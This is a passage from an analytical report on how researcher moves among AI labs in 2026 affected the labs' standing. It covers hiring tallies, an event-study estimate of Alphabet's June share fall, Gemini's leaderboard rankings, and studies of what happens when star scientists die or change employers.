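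The remaining moves get attention mainly when the researcher is well known. Keenable's *More than half of the 39 people who left Google for Anthropic* (2026), an automated search of news and professional profiles, named 39 people who had moved from Google to Anthropic by September 4, 21 of them in research or software engineering. Nobody has checked the list, but even if half the names are wrong, many more people moved than the three AlphaFold scientists the press wrote about. IT168 reports that about 50 researchers and engineers went from OpenAI to Anthropic or Meta in a year, though it doesn't say who counted them.

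Fame can also lead to false reports of moves. On the day Karpathy announced his new job, a post claiming that Twitter co-founder Jack Dorsey had also joined Anthropic became a trending topic on X. 新智元 reports that the claim was false and that users were soon posting that Albert Einstein had joined too.

### How the dates and the list of labs pick the winner

News organisations reported 11 moves between five labs from January to August 2026, and which labs gained or lost researchers depends heavily on the period counted. Barret Zoph, Luke Metz, Sam Schoenholz and Lia Guy went from Thinking Machines to OpenAI in January. In June, Shazeer went from Google to OpenAI, and Jumper, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel went to Anthropic. Lilian Weng reportedly left Thinking Machines for OpenAI in July. In August, Metz moved on to Meta and Zoph to Google. The table gives each lab's arrivals minus its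 departures, by the month of the announcement or report.

| Period in 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta | Thinking Machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | +4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −4 |
| June | +1 | +3 | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| July and August | −1 | 0 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| All 11 moves | +4 | +3 | −3 | +1 | −5 |

OpenAI gained the most people over the eight months. If the count starts in June, Anthropic is ahead and OpenAI breaks even. OpenAI did worst in August alone. If the count goes back to June 2025, Meta's hiring spree dominates it.

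The result depends just as much on which labs are counted. Google appears to have gained in August because it added Zoph and lost nobody to the other four labs, but this count omits the departure of Jeff Dean, its chief scientist. He left early that month after 27 years to start a company with Sanjay Ghemawat, another of Google's most senior engineers. In a note to staff quoted by Fortune (2026), Sundar Pichai described the venture as a public benefit corporation for speeding up discoveries in machine learning, science and engineering. Nolan reports that Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le joined them and that the startup is called Discovery Loop.

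Including them in the table would change Google's July and August figure from +1 to −3. Dean, Vinyals and Shazeer were the three people Google put in charge of Gemini's technical work in 2024. All three left within about seven weeks, but a count of moves between rival labs includes only Shazeer.

Automated tallies have the same weaknesses and also contain factual errors. Keenable, a tool that searches the web and compiles the results, has answered much the same question several times. Keenable's *Meta was the central clearinghouse in the frontier-lab talent market* (2026) lists 68 moves from January 2025 to late August 2026 and shows Meta gaining the most people. Keenable's *The talent war runs one way* (2026) lists only 14 moves and shows OpenAI and Anthropic as the winners. The earliest of those 14 was in July 2025, so the list omits everyone Meta had hired from OpenAI the month before.

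Keenable's *Talent flows out of Google DeepMind and OpenAI* (2026) says that Mustafa Suleyman moved from DeepMind to Microsoft. Suleyman co-founded DeepMind, but he joined Microsoft in 2024 from Inflection, the startup whose team Microsoft hired. Such lists are useful for finding names to check, but their totals are unreliable.

### OpenAI's August and the months after

Keenable's *DeepMind bled in June, OpenAI in August* (2026) lists three researchers as leaving OpenAI in August: Zoph for Google, and Metz and Yang Song for Meta. Only Metz clearly fits that description. Zoph had left OpenAI's sales organisation two months earlier, although the headline of 机器之心's *被开除的Thinking Machines CTO，又离开OpenAI回谷歌了* (2026) also treats his departure and his move to Google as one event. WIRED had reported Song's move to Meta in September 2025, so Keenable seems to have counted it about a year late.

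OpenAI's former head of robotics hardware, Caitlin Kalinowski, also joined Anthropic in August, IT168 reports. She had earlier led work on augmented-reality headsets at Meta and on Mac computers at Apple. Her move strengthens Anthropic in hardware, but it is weak evidence of who will build the better foundation model. August was therefore a mild setback for OpenAI, which had reportedly won back Weng only a month earlier.

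Zoph was Google's most prominent recruit of those months. Zeki's data suggests that Google did better in less publicised fields, with DeepMind gaining ground in robotics and machine learning for science. In some cases, Nvidia competes for researchers in those fields as much as the other AI labs do.

The labs that gained from the autumn's departures are harder to identify, because Andrew Tulloch left Meta without naming his next employer and only some of those who left Thinking Machines reportedly went to Meta. Zeki's figures stop in August. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* has newer data, including a daily archive of Anthropic and OpenAI job postings that Epoch updated on November 25. The postings show which jobs the two labs want to fill, but not who took them or which employers those people left.

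## Whether the moves changed the race

The share price of Alphabet, Google's parent company, is not a good guide to what the researchers were worth, and neither is the ranking of Google's models. Alphabet's shares had their worst day in more than a year on Monday, June 22, 2026, the first trading day after John Jumper announced he was leaving for Anthropic. Kahn was one of many journalists who blamed the fall on the departures of Jumper and Noam Shazeer. The shares were far lower still by early December, but in October a new Google model had briefly taken first place in a leading independent ranking.

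### Alphabet's bad Monday

Alphabet's class C shares closed at $349.68 that day, according to Kaohoon International's *Alphabet Sinks 5% Following AI Talent Loss and SpaceX Investment Decline*. *Alphabet Shares Slide 6% After Top AI Researchers Depart for Anthropic, OpenAI* gives the fall as 4.99%, so the previous close must have been about $368. With roughly 12.2 billion Alphabet shares of all classes, the company lost about $224 billion in market value. Several reports put the loss at $250 billion or more, which fits the fall of 6% or more during the day, before the price partly recovered.

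Some of that loss may have had nothing to do with Alphabet. Economists use an event study to estimate how far a share would have moved with the market anyway, and treat the rest as a reaction to other news:

abnormal return = stock's return − beta × market's return

Beta measures how strongly a share usually moves with the market. Google Finance put Alphabet's at 1.23 that summer, which means that when the market fell 1%, the shares tended to fall 1.23%. If the market fell 1% on June 22, the abnormal return was:

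−4.99% − 1.23 × (−1%) = −3.76%

Thairath's *Google Parent Alphabet Shares Plunge Most in a Year* (2026) reported that Alphabet did worse than the Nasdaq and other large technology companies, so the market presumably fell by less than 5%. The table uses a range of possible market returns instead of the day's actual return, so the result is an estimate, not a finished event study.

| If the market's return was | Alphabet's abnormal return | Value of the abnormal loss |
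|---|---|---|
| 0% | −5.0% | $224 billion |
| −0.5% | −4.4% | $196 billion |
| −1% | −3.8% | $169 billion |
| −2% | −2.5% | $113 billion |

The market would have had to fall 4.1% to explain the whole drop, and it rarely falls that much in a day. An abnormal return also means little unless it is larger than the share's ordinary swings. If Alphabet's price typically moves 1.5% a day for company-specific reasons, a fall of 3.8% is about two and a half times the usual swing. Something besides the general market was probably pushing the shares down.

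But an event study can't separate the effects of news that arrives together, and several pieces of news arrived that weekend. Kaohoon International also blamed a fall in the value of SpaceX, in which Alphabet owns about 5%. A Fortune headline alongside Kahn's article reported that markets were tumbling worldwide as the Federal Reserve reset expectations, and that SpaceX had lost $400 billion in value. Even if SpaceX lost all of that on Monday, Alphabet's share of the loss would be $20 billion, or less than 0.5% of Alphabet's own value.

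Worry about AI spending could explain more of the fall. *Alphabet Shares Plunge 6%* lists it as a cause alongside the departures and reports that investors also sold other large companies with heavy AI investments. The formula removes only the effect of a market-wide fall, so the abnormal return still includes any fall specific to AI companies. If the market fell 1% and those companies fell 2 percentage points more than their betas would predict, news about Alphabet itself could explain only about 1.8 percentage points of its fall.

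The timing also makes it harder to blame the researchers. News of Shazeer's move was out by Thursday, June 18, and investors could trade on it all that day. Southern noted that the stock held up in the days after the news, but only one of those was a trading day. Nasdaq's *Historic Stock Lookup* has no prices for Friday, June 19, a public holiday in the United States. Jumper announced his move that Friday, so investors could not react until Monday.

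ProfitBridge's *Alphabet* (2026) lists a closing price of $358.16 for the class C shares on June 12. The shares therefore rose about 2.8% over the week in which Google lost a leader of its most important model, then fell 5% after it lost a scientist who had no comparable role in that model. If investors were pricing each man's work, they misjudged which loss was greater.

Investors may instead have seen one departure as a personal choice and two as a pattern, especially after a long weekend of alarmed articles. Some support for this comes from Thursday, June 25, when Alphabet's shares lost their gains after CNBC said more Google researchers were planning to join Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Benzinga's *Alphabet Hit By Another Wave Of AI Departures* (2026). Technology shares were falling again by the next morning, so the wider market may have contributed to this drop too.

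The departures probably contributed to the June 22 fall, but more likely because they led investors to question whether Google could keep up in AI than because Google lost two people's work. The abnormal loss of $169 billion was more than 60 times what Google had paid in the Character.AI deal. Morningstar's *Alphabet* valued the shares at $433 and called the fall an overreaction and a buying opportunity, because Google still had its own chips, data centres, models and popular products.

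### What moved the price afterwards

Anyone who took that advice had still not made a profit in December. Google Finance's *Alphabet Inc Class A* shows the class A shares, which trade at nearly the same price as class C, closing at $342.36 on September 24. By then investors were more worried about Alphabet's spending. On July 23 the shares fell more than 7% after Alphabet raised its planned investment for 2026 to as much as $205 billion, Fortune (2026) reported. Alphabet's free cash flow, the money left after investment, had turned negative for the first time since the company went public in 2004. The shares fell even though cloud revenue had grown by 82%.

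FN2's *Earnings Intelligence* estimates the abnormal part of the July fall at 5.7%, more than any figure in the June table. So a higher spending plan seems to have troubled investors more than losing a Nobel laureate and a leader of Gemini in the same week.

On October 28 Google released Gemini 4 Carbon, which took first place on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index. About three hours later Alphabet discussed its quarterly results with investors, and its shares fell by more than 10% in after-hours trading. Huxiu's *谷歌发布Gemini 4 Carbon并登顶Artificial Analysis智能指数，Alphabet三季度自由现金流为负* (2026) attributes the fall to advertising revenue about $1.4 billion below expectations and a negative cash flow of $9.1 billion, so investors were not reacting to the quality of Google's best model.

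The shares sank to $238.05 in November, then recovered by about 15%, to roughly $274, according to *Alphabet-Aktie +15%* (2026). Much of the rebound came on November 30, when they rose 7.35% after the investment bank Jefferies praised Google's newest model, Gemini 4 Neon. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end higher last day of November as tech leads rebound* (2026) gives the S&P 500's gain that day as 0.65%. With the class A shares' beta of 1.22, the abnormal return was:

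7.35% − 1.22 × 0.65% = 6.56%

At least part of that gain seems to have come from a wider rise in AI shares rather than from Neon. Neon had already been out for 12 days, and Anthropic's shares, which Google's model would not have lifted, rose by 15.86% on the same day. Reuters' *Wall Street climbs; Alphabet and other AI stocks rebound* (2026) describes a recovery across AI shares after a sell-off. The formula gives a misleading answer here even though the market's return is known exactly, which is a good reason not to rely heavily on the June estimate.

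Alphabet's shares fell 2.7% on December 2 (*Alphabet Aktie*, 2026), and dpa-AFX's *AKTIE IM FOKUS* (2026) attributed the fall to new AI investment plans. That left the shares at around $266, more than a quarter below their price before Jumper's announcement. The later falls had other causes, so the low price in December isn't evidence that the departures did lasting damage.

### The model that never came

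The strongest evidence in June that Google was slipping was that it had not released Gemini 3.5 Pro, which it had said in May it was preparing for June. On June 22 the mtslive newsletter *6/22* called the model "nowhere to be found". It judged the smaller Gemini 3.5 Flash, then a month old, to be roughly level with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released in December 2025.

Google's models did better on leaderboards than the coverage suggested. In a June 7 ranking, MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026) placed Gemini 3.1 Pro fourth with a score of 57.2, about four points behind Claude Opus 4.8 and three behind GPT-5.5. Gemini 3.5 Flash was seventh. Kahn described Google's top models as often outside the top five, which on this list is true of Flash but not Pro.

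Google had also led recently. *Gemini Takes the Lead* reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro topped the same index on its release, and according to Huxiu, it still shared first place with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 in April. In June it was only 0.1 points behind Opus 4.7, but Anthropic and OpenAI had each released a better model since.

Gemini 3.5 Pro appears never to have been released. iFeng's *Gemini 4 Carbon正式发布，哈基米重回世界第一* (2026) describes a run of Flash models, from 3.5 to 3.8, without the expected flagship. On September 30, Google released Gemini 4 Argon, at first only to selected users. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) called it Google's first proprietary model above the Flash class in over seven months. Argon scored 53, the same as GPT-6 Astra, and put Google back among the top three labs.

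Carbon followed four weeks later with a score of 59, one point ahead of Claude Opus 5.5. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) found that it came first in four of the nine tests because of its reasoning, knowledge and science, but did not lead in coding or knowledge work. It too was available only to selected users at first. Developers told Huxiu that it generated text two to four times more slowly than before, and its hallucination rate, the share of questions it answers wrongly when it should admit ignorance, was 11%, up from Argon's 4%.

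By November 17 Claude Fable 5.2 was first and GPT-6.2 Astra second. The next day Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) ranked Neon, Google's fourth model in seven weeks, third with 61 points. Neon beat Carbon by only one point, but it took about 21 minutes per task instead of 36 and cost 17% less at standard prices. Anyone could use it through Google's programming interface. Constantin's *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’* (2026) reported that it also replaced Argon in the Gemini app.

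| Date (2026) | Anthropic's best | OpenAI's best | Google's best |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Joint first (Claude Opus 4.7) | Joint first (GPT-5.4) | Joint first (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| June 7 | 61.4 (Claude Opus 4.8) | 60.2 (GPT-5.5) | 57.2 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| October 27 | 58 (Claude Opus 5.5) | 57 (GPT-6 Astra) | 50 (Gemini 4 Argon) |
| October 28 | 58 (Claude Opus 5.5) | 57 (GPT-6 Astra) | 59 (Gemini 4 Carbon) |
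| November 18 | First (Claude Fable 5.2) | Second (GPT-6.2 Astra) | Third, with 61 (Gemini 4 Neon) |

Scores from June and the autumn are not comparable because the test changed. On June 16, two days before the news about Shazeer spread, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave more weight to the work of AI agents, and in October it replaced most of the tests. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 57.2 in early June and 30 on the version in use at the end of September.

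Between October 27 and 28, when Carbon replaced Argon as its entry in the ranking, Google went from eight points behind Anthropic to one point ahead. Its researchers did not improve that much in a day, and Carbon must have been nearly finished while Argon was still the entry. A lab's position therefore depends heavily on how recently it has released something.

### Why the ranking can't yet price the hires

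Google was three points behind OpenAI before Shazeer left Google for OpenAI, and two points ahead by October 28. A simple before-and-after comparison would suggest that his departure helped Google.

The autumn's models probably came from work Google had begun long before. Argon appeared 15 weeks after Shazeer announced his move, and he had reportedly led pretraining for the newest generation of Gemini. If that generation became Gemini 4, Google climbed the rankings in October partly because of Shazeer's work, though he was by then employed by OpenAI. Losing him would hurt only the models whose design Google settled after June.

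Jumper's case is similar. He had reportedly been working on coding, where Google was weak, and by November that weakness had largely gone. Neon scored 59 on Artificial Analysis' separate index for coding agents, against 58 for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, at about half their cost per task or less. Jumper may have contributed to this before he left, or others may have done it without him.

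Anthropic had even less time to benefit from hiring Jumper, who had not yet started there when Fable 5.2 took first place, if the reports of his garden leave are right. Andrej Karpathy had been there for about six months, and Shazeer had been at OpenAI for no more than five when GPT-6.2 Astra came out. Either of them could have improved a late stage of training or found a cheaper way to run a model. But judging by how long Meta's 2025 recruits needed, the first models that these researchers shape from the start will probably come out in 2027.

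Even those models won't show on their own whether the moves changed the race, because by then each lab will also have more chips, more data, better AI tools and hundreds of less famous recruits. A fair test would compare Google's progress with what it would have been if Shazeer had stayed, which nobody can observe.

### What happens to colleagues when a star disappears

Economists have studied sudden deaths to estimate how losing a scientist affects a group's output. A scientist who changes jobs may be leaving a group that is already in trouble, so a later drop in its output might be due to that trouble and not to the departure. Sudden deaths avoid this problem because the scientist didn't choose when to leave.

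In *Superstar Extinction* (2010), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang measured how the output of coauthors changed after 112 eminent academic scientists died prematurely and unexpectedly. They chose these stars by criteria such as research funding, citations and membership of the National Academy of Sciences. The stars had 8,220 coauthors, according to MIT News. After a star's death, the coauthors' publication rate, adjusted for quality, fell by 5% to 8% on average and did not recover. The decline was greatest among coauthors whose subjects overlapped most with the star's.

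If 200 people worked closely with Shazeer at Google and each became 5% to 8% less productive, Google would lose the work of 10 to 16 people in addition to Shazeer's own. The overlap result suggests that most of the lost productivity would be among people working on architecture and pretraining. This would be unwelcome but manageable for a company that employs thousands of AI researchers.

A loss of that size could still change who comes first, since Carbon took first place by one point. On one version of the Intelligence Index, Google gained 23 points in the roughly seven months between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Argon, or about 16 points every five months. If the whole lab had worked 5% to 8% more slowly, it would have gained 0.8 to 1.3 fewer points in five months. That difference is too small to detect in a score that also depends on release dates and changes to the test.

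The effect of losing a researcher might be smaller or larger in an AI lab than in a university. It could be smaller because a large lab keeps its code, data and records of past experiments, and can give the researcher's project to a colleague the same day, whereas a professor's death may end the laboratory. It could be larger because a researcher who moves to another lab goes to work for a competitor, unlike the scientists in the study, who died. The study also measured published papers, which are a poor measure of what a researcher adds to a commercial model whose design is secret.

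A follow-up gives Google some reason for optimism. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2015) examined the fields of 452 star life scientists who died early. Former collaborators published much less in those fields afterwards, while people who had never worked with the star published about 8% more. While the star was alive, these newcomers may have been reluctant to challenge the star or found it hard to enter a field dominated by the star's circle.

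Something like this could happen inside a lab, where senior researchers influence which experiments get chips. If Shazeer had been sceptical of some alternative to his favoured designs, its supporters might now have a better chance of getting chips to test it. The analogy is limited because a Google researcher still needs a manager's approval, whereas a university scientist can enter a new field without asking the dead professor's employer.

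### What happens to a star who moves

*The Risky Business of Hiring Stars*, published in 2004 by Boris Groysberg, Ashish Nanda and Nitin Nohria, examines what a new employer gets when it hires a star. The researchers followed 1,052 star stock analysts at 78 investment banks in the United States from 1988 to 1996. Investors ranked analysts every year in a magazine survey, so the researchers could see how an analyst did before and after changing banks.

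Of the analysts who moved, 46% did poorly in the following year. Their performance dropped by about 20% on average and had not returned to its old level five years later. The hiring banks' share prices also fell by an average of 0.74% when the hires were announced. Groysberg and his colleagues concluded that much of what looked like personal talent had depended on the old bank's colleagues, information and systems.

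AI researchers probably depend on their employers at least as much. Someone who trains models at Google uses chips that Google designed, software written for those chips and years of internal results. At OpenAI, Shazeer has to learn different systems and work out whose judgement to trust. His years at Character.AI, without Google's computers, fit the Wall Street pattern fairly well.

There are also reasons to expect a smaller loss. An analyst's ranking depends partly on votes from clients, whom the bank's sales staff help look after, but whether a new architecture works does not depend on votes. OpenAI also has the computing power that Character.AI lacked.

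Analysts who moved with colleagues saw their performance fall less than those who moved alone, presumably because they kept some of the colleagues who had helped them do well. In this respect, Anthropic's three recruits from AlphaFold may be safer hires than Shazeer if they work together again, since he seems to have gone to OpenAI without a group from Google.

The two bodies of research suggest that a move can hurt the old lab more than it helps the new one. They are less useful for judging the very best researchers, because both report averages, and most star biologists and analysts have no chance of inventing another architecture as important as the transformer. If Shazeer has even a small chance, his value to OpenAI could be far higher than these averages would predict, but research on biologists and analysts can't be used to estimate that chance.

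### Are people what decides who leads?

A researcher at a frontier lab told mtslive that "maybe 50 people" in the world understand how to train a frontier model from beginning to end. If that is right and Shazeer is one of them, he is 2% of that group, and no number of ordinary recruits would replace him quickly. This is the best argument for taking the June moves seriously. But the figure is one anonymous person's guess, and researchers at frontier labs benefit financially from the belief that people like them are scarce.

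All three people Google had put in charge of Gemini's technical work in 2024 had left by early August 2026, and its next flagship model came out at the end of September. That makes it harder to believe that the moves changed the race, at least over a few months. Either Google had other people who could do the job, or the three had done the essential part before they left. Models released in the second half of 2027 should help show which is true.

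Computing power is the explanation that companies most visibly act on. According to Huxiu, Alphabet invested $51.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026, much of it for AI. That is 19 times what it had paid to get Shazeer back. Google credited Argon's unusually good result partly to more computing power. But computing power doesn't explain why Google was behind Anthropic in June, since Anthropic had been short of chips. It does more to explain which companies are in the race at all, as Character.AI's exit showed.

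Revenue helps a lab mainly by funding computing power and pay. According to Google Finance, Alphabet took in $119.8 billion in the second quarter and made an operating profit of $40.8 billion. It spent $18.2 billion on research and development. That money let Google go seven months without a new flagship model and then return to first place, while a startup that missed a model generation might not get the money for another attempt. But Google had this advantage in both June and October, so revenue can't explain why its position changed in between. Good models also bring in revenue, so when a rich lab is ahead, it's hard to tell whether its revenue caused the lead or resulted from it.

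Organisation is a better explanation for the June episode than a lack of talent. Google had people, chips and money, yet it did not deliver the model it had announced. mtslive gives a larger example from the mid-2010s, when Google had two of the world's leading AI labs, DeepMind and Google Brain, and enormous advantages in computing power, data, cash and talent. Yet OpenAI was the first to build a successful business on Google's transformer. Google was slow to use what it had, so more talent would hardly have helped.

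The case isn't proved, because outsiders don't know what happened to Gemini 3.5 Pro. Google may have been slow to approve it, a training run may have gone wrong, or the model may have been too weak to be worth releasing once Anthropic and OpenAI had moved ahead. August's change of leadership at Google DeepMind could have made managers quicker to release models that were nearly ready, which would fit four releases in seven weeks, but it can't have produced Argon from nothing in under two months.

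The effect of losing a researcher is also hard to separate from the effect of problems in the organisation. If Shazeer left because Google was slow, as he did in 2021, then that slowness caused both his departure and the missing model. Google could fix the problem and still lack Shazeer, or replace him with someone just as good who then leaves for the same reason.
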